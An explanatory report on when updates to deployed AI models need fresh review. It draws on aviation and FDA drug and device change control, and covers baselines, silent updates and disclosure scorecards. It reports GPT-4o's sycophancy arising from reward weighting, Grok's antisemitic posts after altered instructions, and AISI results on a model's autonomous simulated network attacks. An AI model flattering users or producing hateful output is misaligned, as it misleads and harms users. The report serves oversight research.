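# Change control for incremental AI model updates: when a modified system needs a fresh review

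## What change control decides and how a deployed model is updated

Change control is the procedure an organisation uses to classify, test, approve and record changes to a system that has already passed a review. Makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices have followed such procedures for decades, overseen by regulators. AI developers also have to manage changes to reviewed systems, but they make those changes much more often. A company tests a chatbot model, releases it, and replaces it a couple of months later with a retrained version, often under the same name.

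A review covers one version of a system. Once engineers change that version, somebody has to decide whether the changed one needs a new review and how much of the old evidence still applies. The baseline is the exact version they compare the changed one with. A trigger is a condition that forces a new review, and good triggers are hard to write. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been trying almost since the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 to define when a change to a device should require its manufacturer to return to the agency.

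### Two ways to get it wrong

If the trigger is too loose, a harmful change goes out unreviewed. The change need not be large. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) described series of aircraft in which each model differed little from the one before, but the last differed considerably from the first. Some airplanes then in production had evolved from models the agency had certified 25 years earlier. Passengers, patients and users bear the consequences of a loose trigger, though they did not choose the change and usually cannot see it. Competitors may bear some of them too. The FAA noted international concern that changed products had an unfair advantage over new designs, which had to meet later standards.

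If too many changes trigger a fresh review, needless reviews delay repairs and improvements, which hurts the manufacturer and everyone waiting for the better version. The FAA argued that forcing the unaffected parts of an aircraft to meet the newest standards could be unreasonably costly and could even reduce safety, because redesign introduces unforeseen problems. One commenter on the rule predicted that certification costs would stop manufacturers from improving existing designs at all, but the FAA disputed this.

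US drug regulations allow companies to make some urgent changes faster. Under *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), a company can ask for a faster review on public health grounds, and it can add certain stronger warnings to a label as soon as the FDA receives the filing. AI developers also need to make urgent changes. After an April 2025 update caused GPT-4o to flatter ChatGPT's users, OpenAI first responded with a late-night edit to the model's standing instructions, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Requiring a full review of every such edit would have left users with the flattering version for longer.

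The manufacturer often decides for itself whether a modification needs a fresh review. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that, for most US medical devices, the company must judge whether its own modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A needless review costs the company money and takes months. A missed review mostly harms other people, although the company bears some of the harm through recalls, lawsuits and lost customers. Companies would therefore probably become too lax in deciding which changes need review unless an outsider can inspect their decisions.

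### What aviation and medical regulators approve

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design, including all its component parts. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides certification into seven phases. Early on, the agency fixes the certification basis, the dated set of rules that the design must meet. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, and tests, inspections and flights follow before the FAA issues the certificate. Under the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the approved "type design" includes the drawings, specifications, dimensions, materials and processes that define the product, so there is a written record of exactly what was approved. A manufacturer can later amend the certificate to cover a derivative, a modified version of the approved design, unless the change is extensive enough to require a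 substantially complete new investigation.

A 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the US device law, is permission to sell a medical device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, in which case data must show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not typically inspect the factory first. Clearance is therefore a comparative judgement, and how much assurance it provides depends on how good the predicate was.

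For a new drug, a company files the application described in the FDA's *New Drug Application (NDA)*. The agency decides whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether its benefits outweigh its risks, what the label should contain, and whether the manufacturing methods and quality controls are adequate. The approval therefore covers how the company makes the drug. After approval, the company must notify the agency of every change to a condition set in the approval, either in a supplement (a filing about that change) or in its annual report.

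For change control, an AI model is more like a drug than an aircraft. An inspector cannot work out a model's behaviour from a design drawing, and a modest change in how the developer makes the model can alter all of it.

### How a developer updates a deployed model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text. This is the expensive stage, and they rarely repeat it. The base model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers use a second stage, called post-training, to shape how it responds to people.

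According to OpenAI, the sequence it uses for ChatGPT begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process scores them using a set of reward signals, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

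How much each signal counts is a setting that engineers choose. In the simplest arrangement the total reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = a₁r₁(x, y) + a₂r₂(x, y) + …

Each r is one signal, and each a is the weight engineers give it. Suppose a blunt, correct answer scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.3 for user approval, while a pleasing, partly wrong answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval counts half as much as correctness, the blunt answer scores higher overall, 1.15 to 0.85. If approval counts one and a half times as much, the pleasing answer scores higher, 1.75 to 1.45. Training then favours the pleasing answer, even though the signals are the same and nobody has told the model to please users. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour.

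Most updates to a deployed model are post-training refreshes, meaning further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a new base model. OpenAI calls its own "mainline updates" and released five major ones for GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch. It often tested many minor adjustments separately, combined them into a single model and then evaluated that model for launch.

That last evaluation matters most because the adjustments all act on the same weights, and good results for each one alone do not establish how the combination will behave. In aviation, an applicant for a changed aircraft must show that the whole altered product complies but, as the FAA put it in 2000, need not prove again those areas where the change has not invalidated the original proof. Engineers can usually tell which parts of an airframe a new component leaves unaffected. After a model is refreshed,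 nobody can yet separate the affected and unaffected parts of its weights with much confidence, so old test results are harder to carry over than they are in aviation.

Other parts of the product can change while the model's weights stay exactly as they were:

- The system prompt is a text of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Editing it takes minutes.
- Safety classifiers are separate programs, usually smaller models, that screen requests and answers and block some of them. A developer can retrain a classifier, which gives the classifier new weights and leaves the main model alone, or can simply move the score at which it blocks.
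- Routing is the software that sends each request to one of several models. A new routing rule can give a user a different model even though no model has changed.

A trigger that refers only to "a new model" misses all of these. The effort a change takes is also a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI reported that its late-night prompt edit was meant to undo much of the damage from a round of post-training. If a few lines of text can plausibly do that, an edit of similar size could also cause comparable damage.

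### What "review" means for an AI model

No US authority issues anything like a type certificate for a general-purpose AI model. The country has no single, comprehensive federal law on the development or use of AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The nearest federal arrangement is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. It asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The 30-day review window is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

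Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, disputes that description and calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The framework does not make it unlawful to release a model without approval, as a licence requirement ordinarily would, though a company may well find a voluntary request from the White House hard to refuse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had not published the text it finalised in August, so it is difficult to judge from outside how the framework works in practice. Conner lists which models it covers among the open questions. For change control, this is the most important question, because it is unclear whether the framework covers an update to a model that officials have already previewed.

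On September 29, six companies made a further voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the terms. State laws in California, New York and Illinois do impose binding duties, mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's registration scheme, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, applies to developers as companies, so a new version of a model does not by itself require a new registration.

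In practice, a review of an AI model is mostly a set of evaluations that the developer runs on its own product. For the gravest risks, the developer follows its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI described its review process. The company scored a candidate model on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, mostly about direct harm by malicious users, could block the launch. A small number of users then received the candidate in an A/B test, which compares ratings and usage of the old and new versions.

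OpenAI did not run every test on every candidate. It checked for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons in "potentially frontier models", and it reserved red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, for frontier models and risky new product surfaces. The company therefore had to classify an update before choosing its tests, and an update that looked incremental could skip the most demanding ones. Not every test could block a launch. Evaluations of hallucination and deception had served mainly to track progress, but OpenAI promised in the same post to start treating such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

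Device makers, like AI developers, classify their own changes, but the FDA requires them to record modifications in change control records, recommends that they document why they did or did not file for a new review, and can inspect their design documentation. Illinois will come closest to this for AI when it begins requiring annual independent compliance audits in 2028. The lawyer Jonathan Tam mentions these audits in *United States*, along with several bills in Congress that would require audits and pre-deployment evaluations but have not become law.

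### The order of the steps

Whoever applies it, change control works best in a fixed order, because most steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

1. Fix the baseline. For an AI model this means naming one snapshot, a fixed version, rather than an alias, a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot.
2. Sort the change by the harm it could do. Drug and device regulators have the most practice at this.
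3. Add the change to those already accepted since the original approval. This total is the cumulative change, and in chains of medical-device predicates it can grow large without any single step looking large.
4. Decide which rules the changed product must meet, those of its original approval or today's. Aviation has a rule for this, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the case to study for how design changes can escape review all the same.
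5. Check the triggers, both those in the developer's own framework and those in law, where the usual term is "substantial modification": a change that makes a system count as new.
6. See whether a regulator has approved the change in advance. A predetermined change control plan lists future changes to a device together with their tests and pass marks.
7. Test the new version against the baseline, with a non-inferiority margin chosen beforehand: how much worse the new version may be and still pass.
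8. Release it, watch it in use, and keep the old version ready to restore, as OpenAI had to do with GPT-4o.

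## Fixing the baseline for comparison

Judging how much a system has changed requires a record of what the reviewers approved, detailed enough to show whether a given feature was present at approval or appeared later. Regulators in aviation and medicine disagree about how much of that detail should bind the manufacturer.

### What regulators keep on file

For an aircraft, the short form of the record is the type certificate data sheet. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet (TCDS) Notes* (2015) describes it as a concise definition of the product as the original manufacturer produces it. By law it is part of the type certificate, along with the type design, the operating limitations and the regulations the product meets. *Approval of Part 21 aeroplanes*, from the UK aviation regulator (the CAA), says the UK equivalent records the certification basis, each approved variant's designation and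 general design information. The list of variants is useful because a family of aircraft can share a name for decades. The type design contains the finer detail, and an applicant for a later change picks one approved configuration to measure that change against.

The baseline is less well documented for medical devices. In a 510(k) review, it is the predicate device as its maker described it to the FDA at the time of clearance. The maker may since have made changes that it judged too minor for a new filing, so the device now on sale can differ from that description.

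Drug regulators have thought hardest about which details should be binding. Their main text is Q12, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. Q12 separates an application's "established conditions", the information considered necessary to assure the drug's quality, from supporting information. A company that wants to change an established condition has to go back to the regulator.

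Agreeing on the definition of established conditions was difficult. According to ISPE, a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, a draft called them "legally binding information", and its distinction between "implicit" and "explicit" conditions drew many comments. The drafters dropped the terms "legal" and "implicit" before the guideline was adopted, according to the Pink Sheet headline *Removal Of ‘Legal’ And ‘Implicit’ Terms Cleared Way For ICH Q12 Guideline*. Even then, EMA's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* said that some of the guideline's risk-based ways of defining these conditions were incompatible with existing EU law.

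Q12 sometimes lets a company make a test binding and leave the settings free, an idea that carries over well to AI. EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* gives an example in which sensors monitor quality continuously during manufacture, so the company may adjust some process settings to get the expected result. Those settings count as supporting information, while the sensor tests used for quality control are established conditions. This gives the manufacturer more freedom, but it only works if the tests would catch a bad batch.

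### What the record for an AI model must contain

A deployed model needs a longer record than its name suggests. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list a dozen or so things that a provider can alter after release, most of them outside the model's weights. At a minimum the record should contain:

- The weights. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, is enough to identify them, because altering a single number in the file produces a different hash.
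- The system prompt, exactly as the model receives it, including any text that other software adds on the way.
- The safety classifiers, meaning their own weights and the scores at which they block.
- The tools that the model can use, such as web search, and what each of them can reach.
- The routing rules, which determine the group of servers that handles a request as well as the model.
- The numerical precision, or how many binary digits the computer uses for each number, together with the code that picks words from the model's probabilities. Providers often run a model at lower precision to save money.

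Tools are the hardest of these to pin down, because their contents change without the developer doing anything. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" (company statement quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI responded by editing the prompts. A record can state that a model had web search on the day of its review, but the web content available to the model will keep changing.

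### Grok's extra instructions

The meme came from a worse failure a few days earlier, on July 8, when the version of Grok that replies to posts on X produced antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that a software update upstream of the bot, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, had unexpectedly restored a set of outdated instructions. Under these instructions, Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and was supposed to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce any views already in a thread, including hateful ones.

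The update was live for 16 hours. In a passage quoted by the technology site Wccftech, xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". If so, a baseline of the weights alone would have shown no change between July 7 and July 8. A stored copy of the full text reaching the model would have revealed the added lines immediately, although engineers would still have needed experiments like xAI's to find which lines caused the problem.

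A published prompt is a poor substitute for that copy. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had edited Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". So the instructions changed twice within days, once deliberately and once by accident, and someone relying on the public text would probably have known only about the deliberate change.

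All of this rests on xAI's word. Ha (2025) reported in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts* that a historian considered the explanation "easily falsified". Engadget also noted that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which does not fit well with xAI's account that Grok was echoing users. Musk had also announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the incident. Without a dated record of each component, outsiders cannot tell how much that improvement contributed.

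### Faults in serving Claude

From early August 2025, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline entirely to bugs in the infrastructure that serves the models.

Starting August 5, one bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users were affected much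 more than the averages suggest.

Another bug was a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that made no sense in context, and some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of their answers.

The remaining bug shows why the record should include numerical precision. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate code then picks one. Anthropic's models computed the probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, ran some operations in 32 bits. The numbers 0.4005 and 0.4010 round to the same value in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in 32 bits. Operations that should have identified the same token as most likely therefore sometimes identified different ones,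 and the most likely token dropped out of consideration.

Anthropic had patched a symptom of this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the root cause, and removed the patch. The patch had been masking a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. With certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic repaired this by switching to an exact method. The repair also changed the models' behaviour slightly, and Anthropic warned that a few users might need to readjust a sampling setting.

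Anthropic checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial release to a small group. Its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. In August 2025, the tests were therefore too insensitive to support the drug regulators' approach of binding developers to a test instead of to their settings. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better separate working from broken implementations, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service. Until such checks have a track record, the settings should stay in the baseline.

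Anthropic's account is also self-reported, but it is easier to believe than xAI's. Anthropic published code, gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduces the deeper bug, and admitted that it could not reproduce that bug on Sonnet 4.

### One name, several versions

The same model name can also refer to different sets of weights. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and may give testers one checkpoint and customers another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It tested both on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours.

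In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the earlier checkpoint completed the whole simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In a later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the most advanced systems can do.

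The comparison is only fair if both checkpoints had the same token budget and agent software. The token budget, which limits how much text a model can process and produce in an attempt, seems to match: AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in the first test and reported the same limit for the simulations in its later post. AISI does not say whether the software that lets the model act as an agent was also the same. The sample is also very small, with ten attempts for each checkpoint. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for 3 against 6 successes, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

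Other evidence makes a real difference more likely. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the early checkpoint very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the later one well ahead of GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). The index includes AISI's simulations, so it isn't fully independent confirmation, but most of the benchmarks came from elsewhere.

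Epoch AI also found that Anthropic gave its partner companies the stronger checkpoint on April 7. AISI's first published results therefore described a weaker model than the one those companies were already using under the same name. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes that view to scores from the early checkpoint.

### What developers disclose

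Customers of an AI company usually send requests to a model from their own software through an API. Many of them specify the model by an alias, a name that can stay the same when the model behind it changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these in its release notes, so a diligent customer could keep up. But a customer who tested the model once and then left the software alone would have been using a series of different models.

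The same authors built a Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much developers disclose about changes after release. Its 29 questions cover topics such as version names, changelogs and the link between safety evaluations and the models on sale. They applied it to nine companies that sell access to their own models, and used four additional questions for seven hosts, which run models on their servers for customers. One person scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores, but did not rescore the companies.

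The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The total is a crude measure for present purposes, because a long notice period before a model's retirement can earn up to three points while naming the evaluated snapshot earns one. The individual answers are more useful:

| What outsiders can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
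| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in the changelog | 2 |
| The exact snapshot that the safety evaluation tested | 1 |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish serious safety evaluations, but it is hard to tell which model an evaluation describes. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers use dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't specify which snapshot produced the results. Of these companies, only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and even its report on Claude Opus 4.7 gives some dangerous-capability results as the highest score across several internal snapshots, some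 with the safeguards removed.

Chatbots are more opaque than APIs. None of the seven developers that offered both disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot used at a given time.

Two of the hosts show that better records are feasible. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which none of the other six does. Replicate identifies every deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash and return to that exact version. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the version the hash refers to, but an alias requires much more trust.

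The scorecard measures disclosure, so a company with a low score may still keep excellent internal records. Abraham and Bucknall, who also propose triggers for re-evaluation, acknowledge this, as well as that a single rater did the scoring and that Meta's API was partly closed to them during the study. The scores also describe practices at one point in time, and companies can change those practices quickly. The finding that no outsider can match a served model to its evaluation is more reliable than the ranking, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples and one documented case would have refuted it.

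### Detecting changes from outside

Researchers who can't see a developer's records can still test its product repeatedly. Chen and colleagues were studying how to detect shifts in commercial machine-learning services in 2021, before the current models, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou published a study of changes in ChatGPT's behaviour in 2024. Abraham and Bucknall cite both, along with newer methods designed to need fewer queries.

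The basic method is to send a fixed set of prompts at two times and compare the answers. Because models choose words partly at random, two batches will differ even if nothing has changed, so the tester has to work out how much difference chance would produce. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question half the time. With n answers in each batch, the standard error of the difference between the two shares of "yes" answers is √(0.5/n). For 100 answers per batch that is about 7 percentage points, so the share would have to move by about 14 points before a tester could be reasonably confident of a change. More prompts and more answers lower that threshold but cost more to run. Some services also return the model's probabilities for each word, which carry much more information than the word alone. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) have proposed monitoring those probabilities.

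Intermittent faults are much harder to catch. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, an outsider would have needed about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of having even one misrouted, and would then have had to recognise the answer as unusual. Sticky routing would have made detection harder still, because repeated requests from one tester were not independent. The outsiders who noticed were ordinary users, whose complaints eventually led Anthropic to investigate.

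A positive result shows that something changed, but not whether the cause was the weights, the prompt or a compiler. A test through the API may also miss changes to the chatbot. Regulators would need the developer's own records to learn more.

Developers' contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine developers in the scorecard have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so. Cohere, which has one of the two highest scores for disclosure, explicitly prohibits it. Others ban using the service to build competing products. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

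## Sorting changes by risk in drug manufacturing and medical devices

Once a company has fixed its baseline, it has to decide how much scrutiny each change needs. US drug regulators sort changes mainly by their possible effect on the product and, through it, on the patient, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. A company can remove all the colouring from a tablet without affecting the patient, but a tiny amount of extra lubricant can slow the release of the drug.

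### Three tiers for drugs

The main US rule is section 314.70 of Title 21 in the eCFR. The test is a change's potential to harm the identity, strength, quality, purity or potency of the drug, as far as these matter for safety or effectiveness. Purity, for instance, covers impurities and breakdown products, and potency covers biological activity. The greater the potential for harm, the earlier the FDA must hear about the change. The FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* (2004) gives most of these examples:

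| Tier | Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Substantial | Get FDA approval before distributing the changed drug | A new sterilisation method; a new chemical route to the active ingredient; a looser pass mark on a quality test |
| Moderate, 30-day notice | Moderate | File a supplement, then wait at least 30 days | Making an ordinary tablet at a different plant that has passed inspection for that kind of work |
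| Moderate, immediate | Moderate | File a supplement and distribute once the FDA receives it | An extra quality test; a new bottle size for a non-sterile liquid |
| Minor | Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | A replacement machine of the same design; less colouring; a different plant for labelling |

If the FDA tells the company during the 30 days that the change is a major one or that information is missing, the company must hold the product back. If the FDA does not respond, the company can start selling, although the agency can still reject the change later and order the company to stop selling.

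The same physical change can fall into different tiers depending on the product. Pressing a code into an ordinary tablet is a minor change, but doing so on a slow-release tablet is a major one because it might affect how the drug is released. The tier can also depend on the direction of the change. A company can tighten the pass mark for a quality test and mention it in the annual report, but it generally needs approval to loosen one.

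If a company's assessment finds that a change has harmed the drug, the FDA recommends seeking prior approval, whatever tier the change would normally fall into. This applies even if the company believes patients are not at risk, as with a new breakdown product that has passed its safety checks. When linked changes belong to different tiers, the strictest tier applies to all of them.

The FDA explained in *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application*, its 1999 proposal for the current rule, that companies must test beyond the approved specification because a changed drug could pass every existing test and still differ in some way that matters. The FDA also kept the detailed lists of changes in guidance documents, which are easier to revise than regulations, so that it could move a type of change up or down a tier as evidence accumulated.

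### Numerical limits for tablets

Words like "substantial" and "minimal" leave a lot of room for argument. For tablets and capsules that release their drug promptly, the FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes* (SUPAC-IR, 1995) sets numerical limits, including some on changes to excipients, the inactive ingredients. A Level 1 change goes in the annual report. A Level 2 change needs prior approval, supported by laboratory tests. A Level 3 change also needs a study in people, unless the company has verified a laboratory test that can replace it.

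| Excipient | Level 1 limit, % of tablet weight | Level 2 limit, % of tablet weight |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | ±5 | ±10 |
| Starch that helps the tablet break up | ±3 | ±6 |
| Film coat | ±1 | ±2 |
| Binder | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| Magnesium stearate, a lubricant | ±0.25 | ±0.5 |

In a 400 mg tablet, a company could therefore change the filler by up to 20 mg at Level 1, but the magnesium stearate by only 1 mg. The filler mostly provides bulk, whereas magnesium stearate repels water, so too much of it can stop the tablet from dissolving properly. The excipient changes must also total no more than 5% at Level 1 and 10% at Level 2.

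The company measures these changes from the approved recipe, including any Level 1 changes it has already made. Otherwise it could use up the allowance, treat the result as the new recipe, and use the full allowance again.

The limits also depend on the drug. SUPAC-IR lists drugs with a narrow therapeutic range, such as lithium and the blood thinner warfarin, for which the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one is small. For these drugs, any excipient change beyond the Level 1 limits counts as Level 3. A 7% change in filler would therefore call for a human study for warfarin, while an unlisted drug that dissolves and is absorbed easily would need only laboratory tests, provided it passed them.

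For many changes, the main laboratory test compares how quickly the old and new tablets dissolve. The FDA gives a formula for the similarity of the two curves:

f₂ = 50 × log₁₀ { 100 / √[1 + (1/n) Σ(Rₜ − Tₜ)²] }

R and T are the percentages of the old and new tablets dissolved at time t, and n is the number of measurement times. Identical curves score 100, and a score of 50 or more suggests that the products are similar. If the new tablet differs by 10 percentage points at every measurement, it scores 49.9, just below the cutoff. Because the differences are squared, one large gap counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same total.

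SUPAC-IR also let a company increase a batch to as much as ten times the size of the test batch and report the change annually, but larger increases needed a supplement. The FDA's 2004 guidance moved most increases in scale for finished drugs into the annual report, so the tenfold limit is now used mainly to choose tests.

In setting these limits, the FDA drew on university research into manufacturing and absorption and, according to its 1999 proposal, on its experience of reviewing thousands of supplements. It is now reconsidering the guidance. In *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry* (2026), the agency defended the risk-based principle but acknowledged that newer guidance, including ICH Q12, might conflict with some of the old recommendations. It took comments until June 1.

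### The single threshold for medical devices

The maker of a cleared device mostly has to decide whether to file a new 510(k) for a change or document it internally. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), it must file if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the device's intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) acknowledges that the agency and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" and "major" differently. According to the National Law Review, an earlier attempt at clarification, in 2011, caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the FDA to withdraw it.

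Under the 2017 guidance, the manufacturer first considers the purpose of the change. A change intended to significantly improve safety or effectiveness probably needs a new clearance, because significant effects include beneficial ones. For any other change, the manufacturer assesses the risks, including unintended ones. A new sterilisation method, for example, might weaken a plastic part.

Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. A change likely requires a new 510(k) if it creates a new hazard that would be unacceptable without mitigation, or if it significantly alters an existing risk, for instance by changing how long the patient is exposed to the hazard.

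Testing comes after this assessment. If a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer must file even when every routine test goes well. Because the standard is whether a change "could" have this effect, a company cannot use its own successful tests to avoid outside review of a risky change. Unexpected results, however, should make a manufacturer reconsider a decision not to file.

In the FDA's worked examples, fairly small details decide whether a change needs a new 510(k). A manufacturer that starts etching a dental implant with acid, a process it has never used before, needs one because acid residue could reach the patient's bone. A manufacturer that puts temporary tape on an implant during production only has to document the change, because published research shows that the tape leaves no adhesive behind. Relabelling a single-use device as reusable usually requires a new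 510(k), but relabelling a reusable device as single-use usually does not, because the risks of repeated use already include those of a single use.

The same threshold applies to software. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) treats bug fixes, patches and "tweaks" as design changes, whatever the manufacturer calls them. An operating-system upgrade, for example, might unexpectedly affect the code that drives the device's hardware. The law firm Sidley (2017) summarises the test as whether the change introduces or modifies a risk that could cause significant harm, or a measure that controls such a risk. Changes that significantly affect what the device does clinically are also likely to need a new submission.

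Two exceptions are relevant to AI. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the 2016 draft of the software guidance said that a manufacturer usually needs no new 510(k) for an update that only strengthens cybersecurity or for one that restores the software to its last cleared specification.

### Letters to file

When a device maker decides not to file a new 510(k) for a change, it writes an internal record called a "letter to file". The FDA recommends that the letter describe the change and the reason for it, compare the device with its most recently cleared version, and explain why the change doesn't require a new 510(k). Ticking "yes" or "no" on the agency's flowcharts is not enough. Someone at the company signs the letter.

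In one of the agency's sample letters, a supplier has stopped making a coated guidewire used in heart surgery, and the manufacturer wants to use the same wire uncoated. The manufacturer notes that the tips of the old wire were already bare, that it has sold another device with an uncoated wire of the same steel, and that there have been no problems with rust. It also checks that the bare steel carries no manufacturing residue. It concludes that the change needs no new clearance.

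The manufacturer's own staff are the first to check such a letter. The FDA expects it to be clear enough for an outsider to follow, and an FDA investigator can demand it, but that may happen long after the device goes on sale, or never. When the manufacturer later files a new 510(k), it should also describe earlier unfiled changes to anything that the first filing covered.

The main weakness of the device system compared with the drug system is that the FDA may never see a device maker's mistake in classifying a change, because the record can stay in the maker's own files. A drug company must report even a minor manufacturing change within about a year, together with its test data, so the FDA has a chance to notice if the company has put the change in the wrong tier. The FDA does require device makers to compare each new version with the last cleared one, which limits gradual drift within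 a single clearance but not along a chain of predicates.

### Eprex: major change, rare harm

Epoetin alfa is a manufactured form of erythropoietin, the hormone that makes bone marrow produce red blood cells. Many people with kidney disease take it for anaemia. In 1998 Johnson & Johnson reformulated Eprex, its brand of the drug sold outside the United States. The old formula contained albumin, a protein from human blood that kept the hormone stable. European regulators worried that blood products could carry infections, so the company kept the active ingredient the same but replaced the albumin with glycine and polysorbate 80, a detergent-like stabiliser.

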